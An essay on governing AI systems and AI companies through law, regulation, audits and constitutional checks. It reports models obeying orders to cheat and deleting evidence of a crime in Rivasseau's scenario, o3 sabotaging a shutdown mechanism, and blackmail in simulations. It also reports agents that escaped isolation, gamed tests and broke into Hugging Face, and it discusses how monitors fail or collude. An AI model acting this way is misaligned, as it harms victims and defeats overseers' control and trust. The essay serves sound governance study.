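David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches, said in October that he had quit because he objected to "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, as reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson's objection is strongest for irreversible harms, such as those caused by thalidomide.

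A few days later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A company that loses skilled researchers may progress more slowly, and it can no longer cite their presence as evidence that it is careful. People who leave can often speak more freely too, but in 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they gave few details.

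A resignation can also be a form of voice. Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, while one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million, according to Fortune (2026).

The main argument for staying is Hirschman's point about the railway. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, after Leike and his co-leader left in May 2024. Its AGI Readiness team ended that October when its leader resigned, and the company disbanded a third such group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, as The Next Web reports. But weak voice may have caused the departures as well as resulted from them. Leike said when he left that safety had already lost out to "shiny products". By August 2024, nearly half the staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, described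 a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about those risks.

A researcher who quits an AI company still has to live with the models it builds, unlike a customer who switches bakeries to avoid stale bread. Hirschman thought this could be a sound reason to stay and fight. He also saw that it could become an excuse for staying, because the worse an organization gets, the more its remaining critics can believe that only they are preventing a disaster.

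Leaving a company can also add to the competition that people object to. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start their own company, as Huamani notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and Anthropic is now OpenAI's chief rival. Samuel Marks, the other colleague who agreed with Coxon, said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

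Whether it is better to stay or leave probably depends on the job. Someone who can delay a release, or who sees evidence of danger that outsiders can't, has a stronger case for staying than someone who mainly makes the models more capable.

### When a machine takes the orders

A company that gives work to an AI agent no longer needs an employee's cooperation for that work. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested how delegating to AI affects honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and always reporting a six earned 60.

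About 95 per cent of people who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program. When they had to specify which number the program should report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. When they trained it by choosing among honest and dishonest examples, about half were. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have produced a similar figure. But far more than one in seven chose maximum profit, and the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. People seem to cheat more readily when they don't have to spell out the cheating.

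In the next experiments, participants gave both a human agent and a language model written instructions for reporting the rolls. The researchers paid the human agents a bonus for following them. When the instructions asked for maximum cheating, 42 per cent of the people obeyed, while GPT-4 obeyed 93 per cent of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Both nearly always followed honest instructions.

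In a second task, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, human agents obeyed 26 per cent of the time and GPT-4 61 per cent. People and GPT-4 each declared the full income 35 per cent of the time, but 39 per cent of the people cheated partially, which GPT-4 rarely did. Conscience seems to have affected how much people cheated more than whether they cheated.

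Köbis and colleagues found little sign that people ask machines to cheat more than they ask other people to. Participants' requests were similar in the die-roll task, and in the tax task they wanted machines to declare 83 per cent of their income on average and people to declare 85 per cent. The greater danger is that machines carry out more of the dishonest requests they receive. If a fraud needed three employees who decided independently, and each obeyed 42 per cent of the time, all three would comply about 7 per cent of the time. At GPT-4's rate of 93 per cent, all three would comply about 80 per cent of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because real fraudsters choose their accomplices and copies of one model don't decide independently.

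The researchers then added warnings, known as guardrails, either to the models' background instructions or to the end of the user's request. One was a general reminder about fairness, another called misreporting dishonest, and the strongest prohibited misreporting rolls under any circumstances. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations of warning and position. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly continued to cheat unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the request. That combination also worked best in the tax task. But a company could hardly write a specific ban for every possible kind of fraud, and someone who wants a model to cheat has no reason to include one.

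### Deleting the evidence

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested models on something much worse than the die-roll task, where only a few cents were at stake. Each model was told to monitor staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency bank, obey the chief executive and, as its main goal, keep the bank profitable. It could send and delete messages. In the scenario, an employee writes that he has found evidence of fraud and plans to confront the chief executive and then tell the federal authorities. The chief executive invites him to the basement. The employee then messages an absent colleague that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model that he has taken care of the employee "permanently" and orders it to delete the man's messages.

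Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they explicitly discussed the fraud or violence first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied. In 16 runs, including all ten with GPT-5.2, the model tried to get help for the employee.

These results don't show how often today's models would cover up a crime. Rivasseau ran the tests in January 2026, and companies have since released much more capable models. He designed the scenario to encourage deletion, even telling the models that deletion could protect the firm from liability. He also based it on a published Anthropic experiment, so some models may have learned from similar examples. He asked the four models that refused if they were in a test. Claude Sonnet 4 always said yes and GPT-5.2 usually did, though the question may have prompted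 that answer.

The differences between models show that whether an AI refuses is largely a design choice. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the messages every time, and its later GPT-5.2 never did. But a model that refuses one kind of order may still obey another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent of requests for maximum cheating in the die-roll task, and in early trials of Rivasseau's scenario it sometimes deleted the messages if he left out the word "bleeding". A model told to pursue profit may also play down a product's risks without being told to hide them.

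Customers also influence the design, because they choose which models to use. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants who could see agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Companies that choose AI based only on results could likewise reward developers whose models refuse least.

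### Should an AI report its users?

An AI agent could go beyond refusing and alert the police or a regulator. In Rivasseau's scenario, refusing to delete the messages does not by itself get help for the employee bleeding in the basement. An agent may be the only witness to a crime, especially if it has replaced employees who would have noticed. It also has no career to lose, so the retaliation that Dyck and his colleagues documented need not deter it.

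False accusations are a serious problem, however. Suppose an AI system handles a million workplace conversations, of which 100 involve a serious crime. If it reports 90 of those crimes and wrongly reports one in every thousand innocent conversations, roughly 1,000 of its 1,090 reports will accuse innocent people. Someone could also forge messages to get a rival into trouble. And a worker who isn't sure whether something she did was illegal would have good reason not to ask the AI.

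It also matters who receives the reports. In a country where criticism of the government is a crime, an AI system that reported crimes would report critics to the police. An AI system that is allowed to act secretly against its users is also harder to oversee, and if its judgement is bad, permission to report users gives it another way to do harm.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic accepted that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle, but it wanted Claude to rule out doing so without authorization for the time being. Anthropic thought that Claude's judgement was not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society had not prepared for such reports.

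A less drastic design would have the agent refuse openly, keep the records and alert a person the company has chosen in advance. Because the chief executive may be the suspect, that person would need to be independent of him, such as a director on the board's audit committee. When somebody may be in immediate danger, the agent could also message people nearby, as GPT-5.2 did. A false alarm would do little harm, because a colleague would only make an unnecessary trip to the basement.

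## What company law and regulation show about constraining artificial agents

Employees can stop some of what a company does by refusing orders, but governments have never relied on that alone. Companies are artificial agents that lawmakers have been constraining for centuries. The English judge Lord Thurlow supposedly complained in the eighteenth century that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Courts therefore had to act on other things, such as a company's money and the people who run it.

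### Six legal tools

| Tool | What it acts on in a company | Does it work on an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | Directors' fear of paying for disloyalty | Only if the system has something to lose |
| Disclosure and audit | Records, and staff who can answer questions | Partly: software can log every action, but nobody can reliably tell what it knows |
| Liability of the firm | The firm's assets | No, because an AI system owns nothing |
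| Personal liability of managers | Their freedom, savings and careers | No, only on the people who build or use it |
| Licensing | Permission to operate | Yes, while somebody controls access to the system |
| Dissolution | The company's legal existence | Partly: its operator can switch it off, but copies may survive |

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. Courts mostly leave directors' business judgement alone but are much stricter about disloyalty. A director who secretly sells her own land to her company at an inflated price may have to hand back the profit, even if no rule mentions land. This flexibility would be useful with AI, since nobody can list every way a system might go wrong. But the duty restrains the director only because she wants to keep her money and reputation.

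Fines on a company fall on its shareholders, most of whom had no part in the offence, so lawmakers also make managers personally liable. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must certify its accounts, and one who wilfully certifies false accounts faces up to 20 years in prison. A government could require the head of an AI company to sign a similar statement about a model's safety tests. That would give her a reason to be careful, but would not directly affect the model.

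Licensing can prevent harm, as it did when the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market. The United States did something similar with AI in June 2026, when it used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before allowing the models back (Fortune, 2026). This was possible because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Companies also need to know what standard to meet, and the White House kept its voluntary framework for testing models secret.

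Dissolution is so drastic that prosecutors hesitate to risk it. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, of obstructing justice. The firm collapsed, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, though most had never worked on Enron's accounts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Switching off an AI system by mistake is easier to reverse, but some systems may resist shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

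### When a company can't pay the penalty

Economists usually analyse fines with a formula that goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1960s. To deter an offence, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain:

p × F > G

Suppose a company can gain $100 million by breaking the law and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. The penalty must be more than $1 billion to deter it. But if the company is worth $500 million, that is the most it can lose, so its expected penalty is at most $50 million. It would still come out at least $50 million ahead on average, even if regulators raised the official fine to $2 billion. To deter it, they would have to raise the chance of detection above 20 per cent or threaten the managers with penalties as well.

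An AI agent that owns nothing can't pay any fine, so F is zero, and the expected penalty is zero even if detection is certain. Courts can fine the agent's owner or developer instead, which works if that person can control the agent and has enough money to pay.

The problem is worse for accidents, where the harm can be far greater than anyone's gain. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion is about to release a system with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it cares only about money, it won't spend more than $1 million on a precaution that would prevent $1 billion of expected damage. Compulsory insurance could reduce this gap, though no insurer could cover the full trillion.

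### Treating an AI system as a legal agent

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines how much of the law of agency can apply to AI. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, as a lawyer does for a client. In Kolt's main example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't say what the agent may sell or how it may treat customers.

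Under the common law, a human agent must interpret instructions from her principal, the person she acts for, reasonably and sometimes ask what they mean. She must tell the principal what he would want to know and avoid conflicts of interest. She can't pass the job to someone else without permission, except in an emergency. Each of these rules addresses a problem that AI agents also have. An AI shopping agent, for example, might favour sellers that benefit its developer. Kolt suggests that the law could presume an AI agent to be disloyal unless it can explain how its actions serve the user.

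Kolt argues that the rules break down when someone has to make the agent follow them. The usual methods are incentives, monitoring and enforcement:

- A share of the profits motivates a salesman, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily value money. Programming it to do so would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many AI failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus can't fix.
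- A person who checks everything an agent does loses most of the time it was supposed to save. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they may fail in the same ways.
- Dismissal, fines, prison and disgrace deter people because people fear them. Giving an AI system a similar attachment to its own freedom could make it resist being switched off.

Kolt also questions whether loyalty to the user is the right goal. An agent that serves its user perfectly may still buy from a supplier that pollutes a river. He therefore wants developers to take account of other people's interests, keep better records of what agents do, and bear liability for harm.

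AI agents may be easier to govern than companies in one respect, because they can have better records. No company has a transcript of every conversation among its staff. But a duty to disclose what an agent knows is hard to enforce if nobody can establish what it knows. The judges in the tobacco case had a similar difficulty with a company whose knowledge was spread among its employees.

### Companies run by AI

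Arbel and colleagues propose giving AI agents something to lose. They imagine a user in 2030 who asks an AI system to speed up his home internet. The system makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models, and together they connect him to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can work out which one made the decision.

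An investigator needs to find the person responsible for an agent and to tell agents apart by their goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the second need with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't change Betty's behaviour. But if each twin cares only that one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both.

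Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register lists its owners. One AI system receives a master digital key and can issue limited keys to other AI systems, such as one that authorizes purchases of up to $100. Anything an AI system does with a valid key legally counts as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp can't escape liability by blaming a rogue copy. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can seize its assets, including the money it uses to buy computing power.

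The proposal uses instrumental convergence as a means of control. An AI system with almost any goal needs resources, so it has a reason to obey a court that can take them away. It also has a reason to share its keys only with systems that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of money, leaving those that behave like agents with coherent goals. They think voluntary adoption won't be enough, and that governments would eventually have to require A-corps for AI agents that act in public and require businesses to check their credentials.

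They also discuss the objection that AI systems don't really want or fear anything. They reply that this doesn't matter as long as a system adjusts its behaviour when an action becomes more costly. Another objection is that an AI system might behave well until it was rich enough to defy the courts. They answer that courts can find and seize registered property more easily than hidden property, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the legal order they profit from. A third is that A-corps could end up owning much of the economy. They reply that governments could tax A-corps and voters could limit their activities. That answer is weaker than the others, because rich companies already spend heavily to influence such decisions.

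The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban algorithms from running companies, because he expects criminals to find such companies especially useful. Arbel and colleagues think registration solves much of this problem, but the deterrence formula suggests that an A-corp with little capital would still be hard to deter. If it has $50,000 and a 10 per cent chance of being caught, its expected loss is at most $5,000, so it can expect to profit from any offence worth more than that. Courts could sometimes pursue the owners of an A-corp with too little capital, but a minimum capital requirement or compulsory insurance would be more reliable.

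The threat also works only on AI systems with goals that extend beyond the end of the court case. An agent that wants only to complete a sale today loses nothing if a court empties its account next year. Competition would not necessarily remove harmful A-corps either. Like the paper mills that dumped their waste, an A-corp that cheats without being caught would have lower costs than an honest one.

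### Promises AI companies make to themselves

AI companies have also tried to restrain themselves beyond what the law requires. Companies have difficulty binding themselves because the people who make a promise can usually change it later. A promise is more reliable if someone else can enforce it.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its board, whose job was to protect the company's mission, kept control after the company took on investors. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the employees' threat to leave was effective because the board couldn't run the company without them.

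In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors. In an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI accepted that its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. Unlike the old arrangement, the agreement gives public officials a specific commitment to enforce.

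Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects four of the company's seven directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) adds that the trust can block some company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), says that the company's charter gives shareholders no way to override the trust, but that the trust's agreement is not public and may contain one. The trustees choose their successors.

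In early October 2026, the trust's majority was less secure than it sounded because one of its four board seats was vacant. If the three directors it had elected disagreed with the three elected by shareholders, the chief executive, who was one of the shareholders' three, could break the tie.

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion. Its filing created five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. New investors therefore can't vote the founders out, whether for being too cautious or for being reckless.

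Investors can still apply pressure by selling. Anthropic was expected to lose billions of dollars in its first years as a listed company and to ask shareholders for patience, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). A low share price would make it harder to raise more money and to keep staff who are paid partly in shares. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives the public little protection, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model could sue over the harm, but not over that failure.

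Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, even if its competitors continued. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment to pause alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others didn't, the least careful would set the pace and everyone would be less safe. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

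That may be a good reason not to pause alone, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise. The episode shows how little a company's own policy can restrain it once following that policy would hurt its business. A treaty or law that applied to every developer would remove much of the reason to break the promise.

The day before the flotation, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic had answered similar criticism from Coxon in September by saying that its safeguards were strong compared with the rest of the industry's.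 Both could be right, since a company can be more careful than its competitors and still be unsafe.

### Protecting people who report

Whistleblowers make fines more effective by raising the chance of detection. In the earlier example, if legal protection for staff raised that chance from 10 to 25 per cent, the company worth $500 million would face an expected penalty of up to $125 million, and an offence that earned it $100 million would no longer pay.

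American law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. Anthropic's staff therefore gained stronger protection when the company went public, if they report that it has misled investors about safety. But building a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal, and a company that has honestly described the danger hasn't deceived its investors.

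California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers some of these cases. It bars large AI developers from retaliating against employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who only makes models more capable may not be protected. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. The law offers whistleblowers no share of the penalties.

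### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

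The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As of 6 December, the commitments were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

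Under these commitments each company hires its own auditor, as Enron did. In a 2013 study, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but when the researchers had the smoke measured again, 59 per cent exceeded it.

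For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that had exceeded the limit, and the factories polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, so an auditor who wants to please an AI company would find it even easier to do so.

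## Constitutional limits on state power as a model for AI

A government can force a company to accept an independent auditor, but no higher authority can force a government to accept one. People who want to limit a state must therefore rely on its own officials and citizens to restrain one another.

### Ambition against ambition

The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, depended mostly on good faith. Congress decided what the war against Britain required and asked the states to supply it, but it couldn't punish a state that refused. Each state gained by leaving the cost to the others, and the states sent far less money than Congress asked for. As Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010) recount in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, James Madison blamed "a mistaken confidence" in the justice, good faith and honour of the state legislatures.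 Congress couldn't easily repair the system, because every state had to approve any amendment, and Rhode Island alone blocked one that would have let Congress tax imports.

Madison helped write the replacement and defended it in a series of newspaper essays. In the best known, *The Federalist 51* (1788), he argues that officials need a selfish reason to enforce the limits on one another. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he writes, since neither the governors nor the governed are angels. A president who enjoys his powers will resist a Congress that tries to take them, if he has the means, such as a veto.

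Branches of government can check each other only if they are independent. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and no control over their pay. He made an exception for appointing judges, because their work requires special qualifications and because he thought judges with permanent posts would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever had appointed them. The branches also need comparable strength. Madison expected the legislature to dominate any republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses elected in different ways. He considered these measures a supplement to elections, the main control on government.

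However, a balance of power protects only the parties to it. Before the Civil War, the North and South tried to keep equal numbers of free and slave states, which gave each side a veto in the Senate. The *American Civil War Project* describes this "balance rule" as a credible commitment that the national government would not harm slavery. The rule restrained the North for decades and harmed enslaved people, who had no veto. Mittal and Weingast (2013) judge in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American democracy could sustain itself by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery.

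### Why a ruler would obey

A president who loses a court case still commands the army, so the court has to rely on the president to comply. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) argues that limits on a ruler last only when it is in the ruler's own interest to respect them, which depends on whether citizens can coordinate their resistance.

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a version of his model with simple numbers. A ruler decides whether to take wealth from two citizens, A and B, who could also represent two regions or classes. Each citizen then decides whether to resist. A citizen who resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both citizens resist. A citizen who is robbed loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3, because the robbery destroys half of what he takes. The table gives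 the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order.

| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robs nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs A and gives B a share | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler robs both citizens. If B resists, A gets 7 by joining in and 2 by staying quiet. If B does nothing, resisting leaves A with 1. Both may therefore stay quiet, although both would gain by resisting together, because neither is sure that the other thinks this act calls for resistance. A written constitution helps by defining in advance which acts do. If it forbids taxes without parliament's consent, both citizens can recognize such a tax as a breach, and each has a reason to expect the other to resist.

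The ruler does better by robbing only A and giving B a share. B then gets 9 by staying quiet and 7 by helping A, so A expects no help and gives up. B may know that the ruler has broken the constitution and still stay quiet.

Weingast solves this problem by having the ruler and citizens play repeatedly. Suppose everyone expects that once either citizen tolerates a breach, the ruler will rob both in every later round. B then gets 9 now and 2 in each later round if she tolerates the breach, or 7 now and 8 in each later round if she helps A. By helping, she gives up 2 now to gain 6 in each later round, so she should help if she values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before it.

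But repetition also helps the ruler, as Cason and Mui point out, because he can punish B for helping A by robbing B next. They tested this with students in the United States and Australia, who played for small sums of money. When the same three people played together for an unpredictable number of rounds and the citizens couldn't communicate, rulers robbed somebody in 88 per cent of the later rounds. When the citizens could privately tell each other whether they meant to resist, the figure fell to 53 per cent. B's announcement mattered most. When only the victim announced that she would resist, both citizens resisted 3 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent when B also announced that she would.

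Privacy also matters. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007), Cason and Mui found that rulers who could read the citizens' messages used them to choose whom to rob. Real dissidents risk far more than a few dollars, so the percentages are weak evidence about actual revolts, but the experiments do suggest why rulers who want to divide their opponents would begin by monitoring their conversations.

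### How well constitutions work

Most constitutions don't last long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) found that only half survive for more than nineteen years. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates a half-life of sixteen years for democratic constitutions. Of about 900 national constitutions ever adopted, only 14 had lasted 100 years by 2014 (The Local, *Norway's constitution beats US rival*, 2014).

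A constitution's survival is only a rough measure of its success, since a country may replace a bad constitution with a better one, and a dictator can keep an old one and ignore it. Design does seem to affect how long a constitution lasts. Ginsburg and Melton say Norway's has lasted two centuries largely because it is easy to amend, whereas the Articles of Confederation, where any one state could block an amendment, lasted less than a decade. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution must also lower the stakes of politics, because a party that expects to lose everything if it leaves office has a strong reason to break the rules and stay.

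In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg report that constitutional rights to form unions and political parties and to practise a religion tend to go with better treatment in practice, but that written guarantees of free speech and bans on torture made little measurable difference. They argue that unions, parties and churches have members, money and lawyers to defend their rights, while victims of torture are scattered and usually alone. This fits Weingast's model, because an organization gives its members a lasting way to coordinate. However, countries choose which rights to adopt, so some of the pattern may reflect the kind of country that protects unions rather than the effect of the rights themselves.

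The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy had ever had a famine. Famine relief is usually affordable, because a famine rarely affects more than a small part of the population. A government learns from newspapers that people are starving, and elections give it a reason to care. Sen mainly contrasted independent India, which has avoided major famines, with China during the Great Leap Forward.

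Critics cite Bangladesh, which held an election in 1973 and had a famine in 1974 that killed at least tens of thousands of people. Sen's defenders can reply that Bangladesh was barely a functioning democracy and became a one-party state in 1975. But Sen's claim gets harder to test each time someone reclassifies a country after a famine. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argued in 2009 that even an elected government may find it rational to do nothing if the starving are a small minority. The same logic keeps B silent when the ruler robs A. Plümper and Neumayer still expected fewer deaths in democracies than in dictatorships.

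Sen himself pointed out a larger gap. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine did in total. Voters and journalists react much more to a sudden disaster than to chronic malnutrition, which kills people every year but rarely makes the news.

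### Constitutions for AI models

AI companies use the word "constitution" rather differently. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution that describes the values and judgement the company wants the model to have and sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill many people. Anthropic says it chose the word more in the sense of a person's constitution, or basic nature, than in the legal sense.

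OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement for cases that no instruction covers.

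Both documents are meant to produce a virtuous agent, and Madison thought nobody should count on having one. But AI companies have some influence over the character of their models, whereas he had none over that of future presidents. Relying partly on virtue is more reasonable for them than it was for him, although it is hard to find out whether the training worked.

Publishing the documents also helps people recognize breaches, which is part of what a written constitution does in Weingast's model. If Claude helps somebody do what its constitution forbids, users, journalists and Anthropic's staff can all see the breach. But they can't enforce the document, and Anthropic can amend it.

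### Checks from outside

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) doubt that models will follow their trained-in principles under pressure. They cite simulations in which models including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail when it served their goals, while acknowledging that this broke their rules. Those models are old now, and a model that behaves better in such a test may have recognized that it was being tested.

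Their alternative is a "governance graph", a set of rules, separate from the models, that specifies who may act, what others can observe, what consequences each action has and who keeps the evidence. In a companion experiment, language models ran competing firms in a simulated market. Without rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the models' instructions made no reliable difference, while monitoring with penalties cut severe collusion to about 6 per cent of runs. The experiment doesn't show that character training fails, because a ban in the instructions is much weaker than months of training on a constitution.

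The effect of fines, like that of written principles, depends on the model's goals. But blocking a payment until a second system approves it works regardless of those goals.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) starts from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents taking cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. They also organized efforts to manipulate the tests, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked.

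Törnberg proposes separating the agents that produce work from those that evaluate it, recording decisions so that others can challenge them, and holding an identifiable person or organization responsible for each agent. He applies these ideas to scientific publishing by AI agents, where an operator would have to earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other people's. He treats these proposals as hypotheses and suggests testing them by running matched groups of agents under different rules.

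In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) instead proposes putting the rivalry inside a single AI system, by dividing it into modules that compete for computing power. One module would handle rules and penalize another for unchecked exploration. Chai accepts that this can only penalize misalignment and make it detectable and correctable. It is also unclear whether modules built and trained by the same designer would have the separate wills that Madison wanted.

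### What the checks need

Madison's remedy for an overly strong legislature was to split it, but a company can't split its most capable model without losing what makes it valuable. Companies often use a cheaper, weaker model to monitor a stronger one, but Pierucci and colleagues warn that more capable agents can learn to deceive less capable ones. A weak monitor can still be useful, just as a clerk who must countersign every payment can stop a much cleverer colleague as long as she can see what the payment is for.

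Collusion may be the harder problem. Presidents and senators have different careers and voters, while a model and its monitor may be copies of the same system. Suppose three monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss about one attack in a thousand, but if they share the same blind spot, they will all miss the same one in ten. Törnberg therefore recommends choosing evaluators from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each one's judgement before it sees the others'. A monitor that the same company trains, pays for and can replace also fails Madison's test for independence, even if it runs on a different model.

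People who oversee AI systems need to be able to talk freely with each other, but the systems they oversee should not be able to do the same. In Cason and Mui's study, citizens resisted more when they could talk privately. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after they had found a private way to talk.

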